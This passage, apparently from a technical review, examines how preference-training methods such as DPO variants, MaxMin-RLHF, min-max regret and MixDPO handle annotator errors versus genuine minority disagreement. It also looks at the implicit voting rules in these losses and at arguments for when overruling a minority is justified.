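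An isolated slip is now just one of its group's many labels, but a group's overall slip rate still matters a great deal. Suppose two equally large groups both prefer response A, and one slips on 5% of its labels while the other slips on 30%. The lowest achievable loss is 0.20 for the careful group and 0.61 for the careless one. The worst-case weighting therefore puts all the weight on the careless group, and the model gives A a probability of 70%. Plain DPO on the pooled labels would give 82.5% without neglecting either group, since both prefer A. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss before comparing them would correct most of this problem and give 84%.

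When two groups have opposite preferences, minimizing the worst group's loss keeps the model from learning either one. In the example where 800 annotators prefer a concise answer, 200 prefer a detailed one, and each group mislabels 5% of the time, the worst group's loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. The implicit margin is then zero, so the model keeps its reference model's balance between the two answers. The result doesn't depend on group size, so even a group of two people would have this effect.

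MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) works with rewards instead of losses. It infers subpopulations from the preference labels, without needing group labels, and fits a reward function to each. It then trains one language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the subpopulations. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that it assigns each annotator to a single cluster without accounting for uncertainty. A few mistakes by an annotator who has labeled few examples could therefore assign all of that person's labels to the wrong reward function.

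Maximizing the lowest reward, a rule meant to protect the worst-off group, can also lead an assistant to omit information that one group values highly. In the Pell Grant example from the previous section, information about the grant was worth 10 to low-income students and −1 to everyone else, and leaving it out was worth 0 to all. If the assistant mentions the grant in a share $x$ of conversations, the low-income students get $10x$ and the others get $-x$. The lowest reward is always $-x$, which is highest at $x=0$, so the assistant never mentions the grant.

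Chidambaram and colleagues minimize the largest *regret* instead, where regret is how far a group falls short of what its own ideal model would give it. The low-income students' regret is $10(1-x)$ and the others' is $x$. These are equal at $x = 10/11$, so the assistant mentions the grant 91% of the time. (Both calculations ignore the penalty for drifting from the reference model.)

Regret also has the technical advantage of not depending on the zero point of each group's reward scale, which is arbitrary because preference labels give only differences between rewards. Adding 11 to all of the high-income users' rewards would change none of their predicted choices, but it would move the max-min solution from never mentioning the grant to always mentioning it. The regret solution would stay at 91%.

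A developer could also apply this kind of caution to individuals. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) shows that replacing the average over annotators with a measure of risk, such as the average over the worst-served 20% of people, gives an objective closely related to worst-group training.

### Inferring the groups from each person's labels

To calculate regret, developers need a model for each group. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a fixed number $K$ of preference types, which no one observes directly, and use expectation-maximization to find them:

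1. Make $K$ copies of the language model and give each type the same estimated share of the population, $\eta_k$.
2. For each annotator $i$, calculate the probability of belonging to each type $k$, given all the labels from that person:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_k(\text{label}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j p_\ell(\text{label}_{ij})}$$

3. Train copy $k$ with DPO, weighting every label from annotator $i$ by $\gamma_{ik}$, update the shares, and return to step 2.

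The method needs an identifier that shows which labels came from the same person, but it doesn't need group labels. The product in step 2 separates Ben from Cleo. Suppose one copy gives long answers a 90% chance of being preferred on every pair, the other gives short answers a 90% chance, and the two types of people are equally common. If Ben picks the short answer all ten times, the odds that he belongs to the type that likes short answers are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. If Cleo picks the long answer nine times and the short one once by mistake, the odds that Cleo belongs to the type that likes long answers are $9^8$, or about 43 million to one. If each had given only one label, and Cleo's was the mistaken one, the odds that each likes short answers would be nine to one, which is wrong for Cleo.

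The mixture puts Cleo in the right group but does nothing about Cleo's mistaken label. The label goes to the model for people who like long answers, which gives it a probability of 10%, so its DPO weight is 0.9.

Developers often want one model for everybody. Chidambaram and colleagues train one in rounds, using weighted DPO. In each round, they measure the model's regret for each type of annotator, then give more weight to annotators whose types have the most regret. Because the weights apply to annotators rather than to individual preference pairs, a labeling error by someone the model already serves well gets no extra weight.

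They tested this on two sets of simulated annotators. In one, 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 opinion-poll questions. The other used the personality test described earlier.

| Final model | Largest regret, opinion polls | Largest regret, personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO model | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Even mix of the group models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

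On the polls, the min-max model nearly halved DPO's largest regret, but on the personalities it reduced it by only 17%. Regret is measured against the group models, so it is only as meaningful as they are accurate. As shown earlier, the personality models predicted their groups' choices poorly, so coming close to them isn't much of an achievement. The poll models were better, with 71% to 77% accuracy, but this was still close to the accuracy of a single DPO model. The best group model was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than that model for Britain, the smallest group, but 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesia.

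The experiments did not include flipped labels, but each simulated user answered by drawing at random from the country's poll results, which works like noise. A simulated Mexican user has an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, regardless of that user's other answers. A real Mexican who opposes the policy probably holds related views on other questions and might form a type with people who share them. Dissent within a simulated country has no such pattern for the method to find.

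Slips cause min-max regret to give a careless group less protection, whereas they cause worst-group loss to give it too much. A group that always prefers A but slips 5% of the time appears to prefer A by a reward difference of $\log 19$, or about 2.9. If the group slips 30% of the time, the estimated difference is only about 0.85, so the group seems to have less at stake than it does.

### Varying how strongly people prefer

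MixDPO, introduced by Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, needs neither group labels nor annotator identifiers. In DPO, the margin is $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the margin's definition and $\beta$ is the same for every pair. MixDPO treats $\beta$ as random, to represent people who feel more or less strongly, and learns its distribution during training:

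$$L_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

Imai and colleagues try two distributions for $\beta$, the log-normal and the gamma. Both allow only positive values, so if $\Delta$ is positive, everybody leans toward the chosen response, some strongly and some barely. The method therefore can't represent Ana and Ben, who lean in opposite directions. The researchers acknowledge that they model how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

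MixDPO nevertheless preserves a 70/30 split in the labels for a single pair. It fits a probability of 0.70, as DPO does, because the predicted probabilities of the two possible labels still sum to one and training still maximizes the log probability of the recorded label.

An isolated improbable label, however, loses influence as it becomes less probable, because MixDPO can treat it as a preference so weak that the choice was close to a coin flip. With the gamma distribution's starting values, a pair's weight falls by a third as $\Delta$ goes from 0 to −30, while DPO's weight nearly doubles. At −100, MixDPO's weight is about a sixth of DPO's, and it continues toward zero. The loss is therefore redescending, though slowly, and reduces the influence of both Cleo's slip and a rare sincere preference. This makes MixDPO more similar to the noise-robust losses than its stated aim of pluralistic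 alignment suggests.

Imai and colleagues compared models by win rate against a version that had no preference training, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Training | PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | HH, Pythia-2.8B | HH, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| MixDPO, log-normal | 59.6% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| MixDPO, gamma | 62.3% | 58.2% | 54.9% |

The gamma version has the best result on PRISM, a dataset built to capture diverse values, and by far the worst on Anthropic's HH data.

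The paper also breaks results down by group, which few papers on preference training do. Under DPO, annotators from less common education levels tended to have lower margins than average, which the overall average hid. With MixDPO, average margins on PRISM rose for every demographic category examined. But a margin here is a difference in log-probabilities, and the same confidence requires a larger margin under MixDPO. At the gamma distribution's starting values, a 95% probability requires a $\Delta$ of about 49, compared with 29 for DPO. Margins could therefore rise in every group without the model ranking any more of that group's pairs correctly, so accuracy by group is needed to tell whether its rankings improved.

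Imai and colleagues also suggest that the learned variance of $\beta$ measures how diverse a dataset's preferences are. This variance fell quickly on HH, which they treat as relatively homogeneous. But HH merges labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict, and the variance of a positive $\beta$ can't represent that conflict. Labeling errors also make preferences look weaker and more variable than they are, so a high variance may partly reflect error.

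*The Sign Estimator* shows that the standard way of combining feedback can give too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

### Holding back where the votes are split

DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, is a worst-case method that changes only the vote on each pair. It takes the share $q$ of votes for a response and assumes that the true share could be somewhat different. If the model currently favors that response, training replaces $q$ with the least favorable value allowed:

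$$\hat p = \max\Big(0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\Big)$$

If the model favors the other response, the adjustment goes the other way. This has the same effect as adding a penalty to the DPO loss that grows with the model's confidence and is largest where votes are nearly even. At $\rho=0.1$, the highest setting in the experiments, a 70/30 vote counts as about 55/45, a 60/40 vote leaves the model with no preference, and a unanimous vote counts in full.

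The paper describes human subjectivity as noise, but its method pulls contested pairs toward an even split, which gives a sincere minority more weight than its share of the votes. If four annotators all prefer A but one clicks B by mistake, the recorded share for A is 75%, and the model's preference for A settles at about 61%. The mistake makes the model less confident about that pair than it should be, but doesn't reverse its preference.

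DPO-PRO needs no group labels, but it needs several votes per pair or a score between 0 and 1. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, as in most human preference datasets, $q(1-q)$ is zero and the method is identical to DPO. A language model acting as a judge can score any pair, but its scores would measure its own uncertainty, and they can be close to 0 or 1 even when people disagree.

In the main test, a reward model supplied the preferences, and the researchers reversed some of them. They write that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level when a reward model does the scoring, but their reported numbers contradict this. With 30% of preferences reversed, DPO-PRO's best win rate was 27.8%, compared with 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO. It did win with 60% reversed, at 24.1% compared with 21.8% for DPO and 21.4% for Dr. DPO. When most preferences are reversed, a method that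 learns less from them has a natural advantage.

### Keeping every rating

The studies above rely on simulated annotators or existing datasets. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings and then trained models on several versions of them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants used a five-point scale to say how much they agreed that a response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response.

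Raters differed in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference on the scale, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". If three raters all thought a response was toxic and each chose between those two options by coin flip, they would differ 75% of the time. The 85.3% therefore shows that exact agreement is rare, but it doesn't show that raters usually hold opposite views.

Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of rating a response as more emotionally aware, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. But people within a group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 inside the gender, political and ethnic groups, so a person's group is a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular response.

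These differences carried over into training. Models trained on women's ratings produced responses that scored 0.035 lower on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 than models trained on men's ratings. The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings:

| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity | Approximate data available |
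|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 | 5,475 ratings |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 | 1,761 responses |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 responses |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 responses |
| Full consensus only | −0.039 | 260 responses |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. However, the methods' training sets differ in size, which complicates this conclusion. The paper does not report the size for each method, so the last column gives estimates based on the totals and the disagreement rate. Keeping all ratings provides about three times as many as keeping one per response, and requiring consensus discards around 85% of the responses. A model trained on 260 examples would probably improve little even if the raters had all agreed.

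The number of ratings can't be the whole explanation either, because averaging leaves one rating per response and does almost as well as keeping them all. Averaging also erases the disagreement, yet it does better than using one rater's rating per response, which preserves the overall mix of opinions in the dataset. These results fit a simpler explanation, that combining several people's ratings cancels out some of their random errors and an average keeps more detail than a majority vote. Detail seems to matter, since reducing the five-point scale to two points weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198.

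The outcome measure also treats lower toxicity as always better. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for toxicity, and the researchers checked its scores against those of two human experts on 50 responses, finding 85% agreement. Lower toxicity by one judge's standard is probably good, but it doesn't show whether the model that kept the ratings of people with unusual views served those people better.

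Ali and colleagues had already removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes, or giving the same answer on all five scales. "All ratings" therefore means all ratings from people who passed this screening for carelessness. The first two criteria don't depend on people's opinions, but the third would exclude someone who sincerely felt neutral about everything.

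### Removing errors before protecting groups

Ali and colleagues' procedure resembles a more general design that removes errors and then protects disagreement. DORO, which Zhai and colleagues (2021) developed for ordinary classification, was an early attempt to combine the two goals. They had found that worst-case training is unstable because it concentrates on outliers. At each step, DORO sets aside a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest losses, and applies worst-case weighting to the rest.

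This works if outliers have higher losses than minority examples, but preference pairs often have no such gap. In the condolence example, setting aside the 5% of pairs with the highest losses would remove exactly the 50 condolence pairs before any protection began.

A two-stage design for preference data would have to judge each label against the person who gave it. Suppose ten annotators each compare a concise and a detailed answer to 100 prompts. Eight of them prefer concise answers, two prefer detailed ones, and all of them slip on five labels. The totals are the same as in the earlier example of 1,000 annotators:

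| Filter | Labels flagged | Slips among them | Sincere minority labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the pooled majority | 230 | 40 | 190 of 190 |
| Against each annotator's own pattern | 50 | 50 | 0 of 190 |

The second stage would combine the remaining labels using a method that protects groups, such as min-max regret, or train separate models. The order matters because protecting groups first would give more weight to slips that had not yet been removed.

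Most of the parts needed to keep disagreement while limiting the effect of errors already exist. In Chidambaram and colleagues' mixture, a developer could replace the DPO loss inside each type's model with a redescending loss. Cleo's slip would then have little influence on the model for people who like long answers, while Ben's identical label would be ordinary in the model for people who like short ones.

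The perfect score in the table depends on every preference being about length. If an annotator likes long answers but wants short condolences, the filter would flag the condolence labels as errors, so it has to take the prompt into account or flag labels for review instead of deleting them. If a developer allows two types and the population has three, a robust loss inside each type will treat the third as noise. Allowing more types risks treating errors as real preferences, because a method that minimizes the largest regret would prioritize a type made up of people who read the buttons backwards.

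Ali and colleagues come closest to testing such a design, but they did not train a model on the ratings they had screened out, so their results can't show how much the screening helped. They also did not filter individual labels or protect particular groups in training. A proper test would start from a dataset with annotator identifiers and real disagreement, such as MultiPref, and add slips to a known share of each person's labels. It could then compare filtering by person, filtering against the pooled data and no filtering, each followed by the same group-protecting method. It would report the share of added slips that each filter caught and how well the final model predicted the choices each annotator made when asked again.

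## When overruling a minority is justified

Even after a developer removes every labeling error, Ana still prefers long answers and Ben still prefers short ones. If one model serves both, training needs a rule for combining their conflicting preferences. Every loss function contains such a rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof looks at the point where training stops. There, changing the score of a response $a$ no longer lowers the loss, which requires

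$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The right side is the Borda count times the number of alternatives. The left side is the model's prediction of the same total, and it rises with the response's score. A response with a higher Borda count therefore needs a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

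Suppose the necklace question has a long answer (A), a medium one (B) and a short one (C). Sixty percent of the annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (medium) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C (short) | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Borda count puts B first. The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. But if the developer first replaces each pair's split with the majority's preference, A beats both other options and comes first, although it is the minority's last choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify this method as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. They note that many developers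 take a majority vote before training and discard the split as noise.

The noise-robust losses described earlier also differ in which answer they put first:

| Training objective | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| DPO | B |
| cDPO or rDPO, c = 0.1 | B |
| DPO on majority-vote labels | A |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 (default) | A |
| Hölder-DPO's empirical objective, γ = 2 (default) | A |

cDPO and rDPO adjust all the averages by the same linear formula, so their order stays the same. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO at their defaults push every pair toward its majority. A developer who switches from DPO to one of them to deal with careless clicks has also changed the voting rule.

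An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, argue that choosing a loss is a normative decision, and they design losses to imitate particular voting rules. One is the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. They imitate it by minimizing $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded label. ROPO adds the same term to DPO to protect against mislabels, and Dr. DPO, which is also a noise correction, has the same optimum at its default setting.

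Borda count favors the 40% here, but not reliably. Suppose the dataset also contains three rewordings of B, and people are evenly split among the four versions. Each version then averages (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.58, which is below A's 0.6, so A comes first even though nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which often produce many versions of one answer.

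The assumption that each response has a separate score also fails for real reward models, because all their scores depend on shared parameters. Ge and colleagues showed that a linear reward model can then score a response below one that everybody likes less. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that this can still happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. Comparisons that are frequent, or whose responses differ a lot, have the most influence on the shared parameters, so the model can rank two similar responses wrongly even when everyone agrees which is better. These constructed cases don't show how often this happens in practice, but they do show that a low score doesn't prove a majority voted against a response.

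### How much people care

Neither Borda count nor majority voting accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover this from comparisons alone. Their proof uses two populations that choose between the same two responses, A and B. In the first population, half the people gain 3 from getting B instead of A, and the other half lose 1. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3. Both populations produce the same 50/50 record, but B is better on average for the first population and worse for the second.

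The necklace rankings also don't show how strongly each group prefers one option to another. If the majority values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 10 and 9, B averages 9.4 and A averages 6. If the majority's values are 10, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 0, 2 and 1, A still averages 6 but B averages only 1.4. Both cases produce the same labels, so someone who wants to maximize total benefit can't justify either rule from the labels, as the Pell Grant example illustrates.

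Halpern and colleagues describe a mathematical result by Gölz and colleagues that supports majority contests when the strengths of people's preferences are unknown. It compares rules by the largest factor by which they can fall short of the best achievable average benefit. The maximal lottery has the best worst case. It chooses the response that beats every other by majority, if one exists, and otherwise randomizes among responses. In the necklace example, it would choose A. When people's choices closely follow their underlying values, Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad. But the result assumes that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much more one person can have at stake than another. It also concerns the average, so a minority could bear the whole loss.

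Developers could ask people how strong their preferences are, as MultiPref does. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another possible signal. But people can exaggerate the strength of their preferences if they know it counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Even plain rankings can reward dishonesty. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. These labels are mislabels because they don't express the annotators' own preferences. But they are in the majority, so a noise-robust loss would treat the honest votes for B over C as errors.

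### Arguments for following the majority and for keeping dissent

Following a majority is easiest to justify on tasks with a shared standard, which is where Fujisawa and colleagues consider their filter appropriate. If each annotator independently gets a question right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and larger groups do better. By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than a single annotator when most people share a blind spot. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

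Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a spectrum, which they adapt from work on content analysis by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein:

- Manifest content is directly observable, such as the number of words in a document. Disagreement here usually means that someone made a mistake, so developers should resolve it.
- Latent pattern content can be defined well in guidelines but still leaves room for reasonable disagreement, as when an image is ambiguous.
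- Latent projective content requires people to draw on their own background and beliefs, for example to identify sexist language. Here developers should preserve disagreement.

Kraus and Kroll also warn against using detailed rules to force annotators to agree. In a study they describe, researchers defined television violence so precisely that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that classification, even though the annotators agreed with one another.

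Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows that the spectrum offers little help when a product needs a single behavior. They had to choose between two filters for a company's question-answering tool, and selected 50 questions that only the stricter one flagged. Eighty people judged whether such questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, but most questions leaned toward yes, so Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter filter, overruling one side even though they had measured the disagreement carefully. They also didn't ask participants whether the tool should block these questions, and someone can consider a question subjective and still want an answer.

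*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) goes further and argues that human variation is worth preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). Researchers first discarded variation as noise and later kept it because it improved their models. On that second view, a developer could drop Ben's labels once they stopped improving accuracy. Xu and colleagues think this is no longer good enough, because language models now influence the decisions and political beliefs of very many people. They want the range of human values to be a design goal from the start.

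A court issues one binding ruling but also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later judges can use. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI systems could likewise record and explain the competing views behind a single decision. They don't conclude that every view must determine an outcome. This seems to be the most defensible version of their position. A view's value for its own sake is a good reason to record it, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy or safety a developer should give up for it.

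They also define human label variation as *legitimate* disagreement, which leaves developers with the hardest part of the problem, deciding which disagreements are legitimate. They understate the difficulty of finding errors too. They cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that fewer than 25% of disagreements come from pure annotation error, but that study had no category for an annotator's own slip.

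Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, defend dissent because it can help people find the truth. They therefore reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. In one example, several people check a model's output for privacy risks, and only one notices a subtle risk, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the output. A majority vote would discard the most important finding, even though the question has a right answer. Learning that well-informed people disagree is also normally a reason to be less confident.

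They don't think every minority position deserves to be kept, and they would judge positions partly by the reasons behind them. They also don't treat membership in a group as expertise. They argue that members of a marginalized group often understand the harms it faces better than others do, but that members gain this understanding by engaging with the problem together, and outsiders can gain it too. Giving extra weight to a demographic group, as some methods in the previous section do, may therefore miss the people with relevant knowledge. The argument applies less to Ben, because his taste for short answers is evidence only about what he likes.

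### Three disputed pairs

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics help against flu. One response is well written and recommends them, while the other is clumsy but correctly explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses. If 70% of annotators overlook the mistake and choose the well-written response, the shared standard justifies overruling the *majority*. Kraus and Kroll's spectrum suggests resolving this disagreement, but the vote would resolve it wrongly, and a loss that pushes the 70% toward 100% would make the model worse. Fazelpour and Fleisher's advice to collect reasons works well here, because a single note that flu is a virus can settle the question. Xu and colleagues' position gives little reason to protect the false answer. But developers should first make sure that the question has only one right answer, unlike the question of when Malaysia became independent.

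Ana and Ben's dispute over length has no correct answer, but a developer still has to choose a default. Following the majority is reasonable because it inconveniences Ben only slightly, and he can undo it by asking for a short answer. This works only if the model can still write good short answers, so training shouldn't teach it that short answers are bad. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that many preferences come with conditions, such as not wanting a behavior by default but accepting it on request. Comparisons of two responses don't record these conditions. A developer who asked about them might find that Ana and Ben agree on a long default with a short version on request.

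Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to move an aging parent into a care home. One response stresses duty to one's parents, and the other stresses that adult children have their own lives to lead. How annotators split depends heavily on where the developer hired them, and the majority in one country may be the minority in another, so a vote is weak grounds for overruling anyone. Kraus and Kroll would preserve the disagreement, and Xu and colleagues would at least record it. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest a balanced presentation when competing views are equally justified. When there is a justified consensus, they prefer to present views in proportion to their support, because balance would exaggerate the support for outlying views.

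Adding a balanced response to the comparisons isn't enough to make the model learn it. Suppose 70% of annotators rank duty first, the balanced response second and independence last, while 30% have the reverse order. The balanced response beats duty 30% of the time and independence 70% of the time, for an average win rate of 50%. The duty response averages 70%, so it comes first under both Borda count and majority voting. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring compromise, but here the compromise loses even though nobody ranks it last. A developer who wants a balanced answer has to either write guidelines that tell annotators to judge balance or require it directly.

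### Overruling on purpose

Developers are justified in overruling some genuine preferences, however many annotators share them. For example, an annotator may sincerely prefer the response that best explains how to poison a neighbor. The label accurately records that preference, but training on it would endanger someone who took no part in the comparison. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard, and that developers need to distinguish legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. By this reasoning, there are limits to the authority of majorities as well as to the protection of minorities. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms.

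A noise setting is a poor way to enforce such a limit because it responds to how unusual a label is, not to how much harm it could do. Hölder-DPO at its default trains the model against the poisoning instructions if 10% of annotators prefer them, but toward them if 51% do, discounting the labels of the 49% who objected. The cautious label about cocaine in the audit of Anthropic's data may have been discounted in a similar way.

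An explicit rule can also go wrong, because people disagree about what is harmful. Suppose a user who already takes a drug asks which combinations are most dangerous. Some annotators prefer a refusal, while others prefer a frank answer because it could prevent an overdose. Both groups want to prevent harm but disagree about how. A rule against all drug information would overrule the second group, and a vote count wouldn't show that they had a safety argument. Before adopting the rule, a developer should read their reasons and find out whether frank answers prevent overdoses.

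An explicit rule has the advantage that others can see it and argue with it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* makes this point against the claim that training on pooled preferences is more democratic. In practice, the pool contains whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget, and the public can't inspect the resulting norms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that researchers report what a system restricts, who set the restriction, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. It adds that for high-stakes uses, justifying the rule may take public participation or institutional approval as well as good predictions.

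For preference data, this means keeping decisions about error separate from decisions about values. A developer could ask Cleo about the slip and then correct it. The developer could keep a sincere vote for the poisoning instructions in the records, marked as genuine, but exclude it from training under a stated rule. The developer could then count how many labels each rule excludes and who gave them. If the rule against drug information excluded mostly labels from nurses and addiction counselors, that would be a strong reason to reconsider it. The developer would not see this pattern if a noise filter had deleted the same labels as errors.
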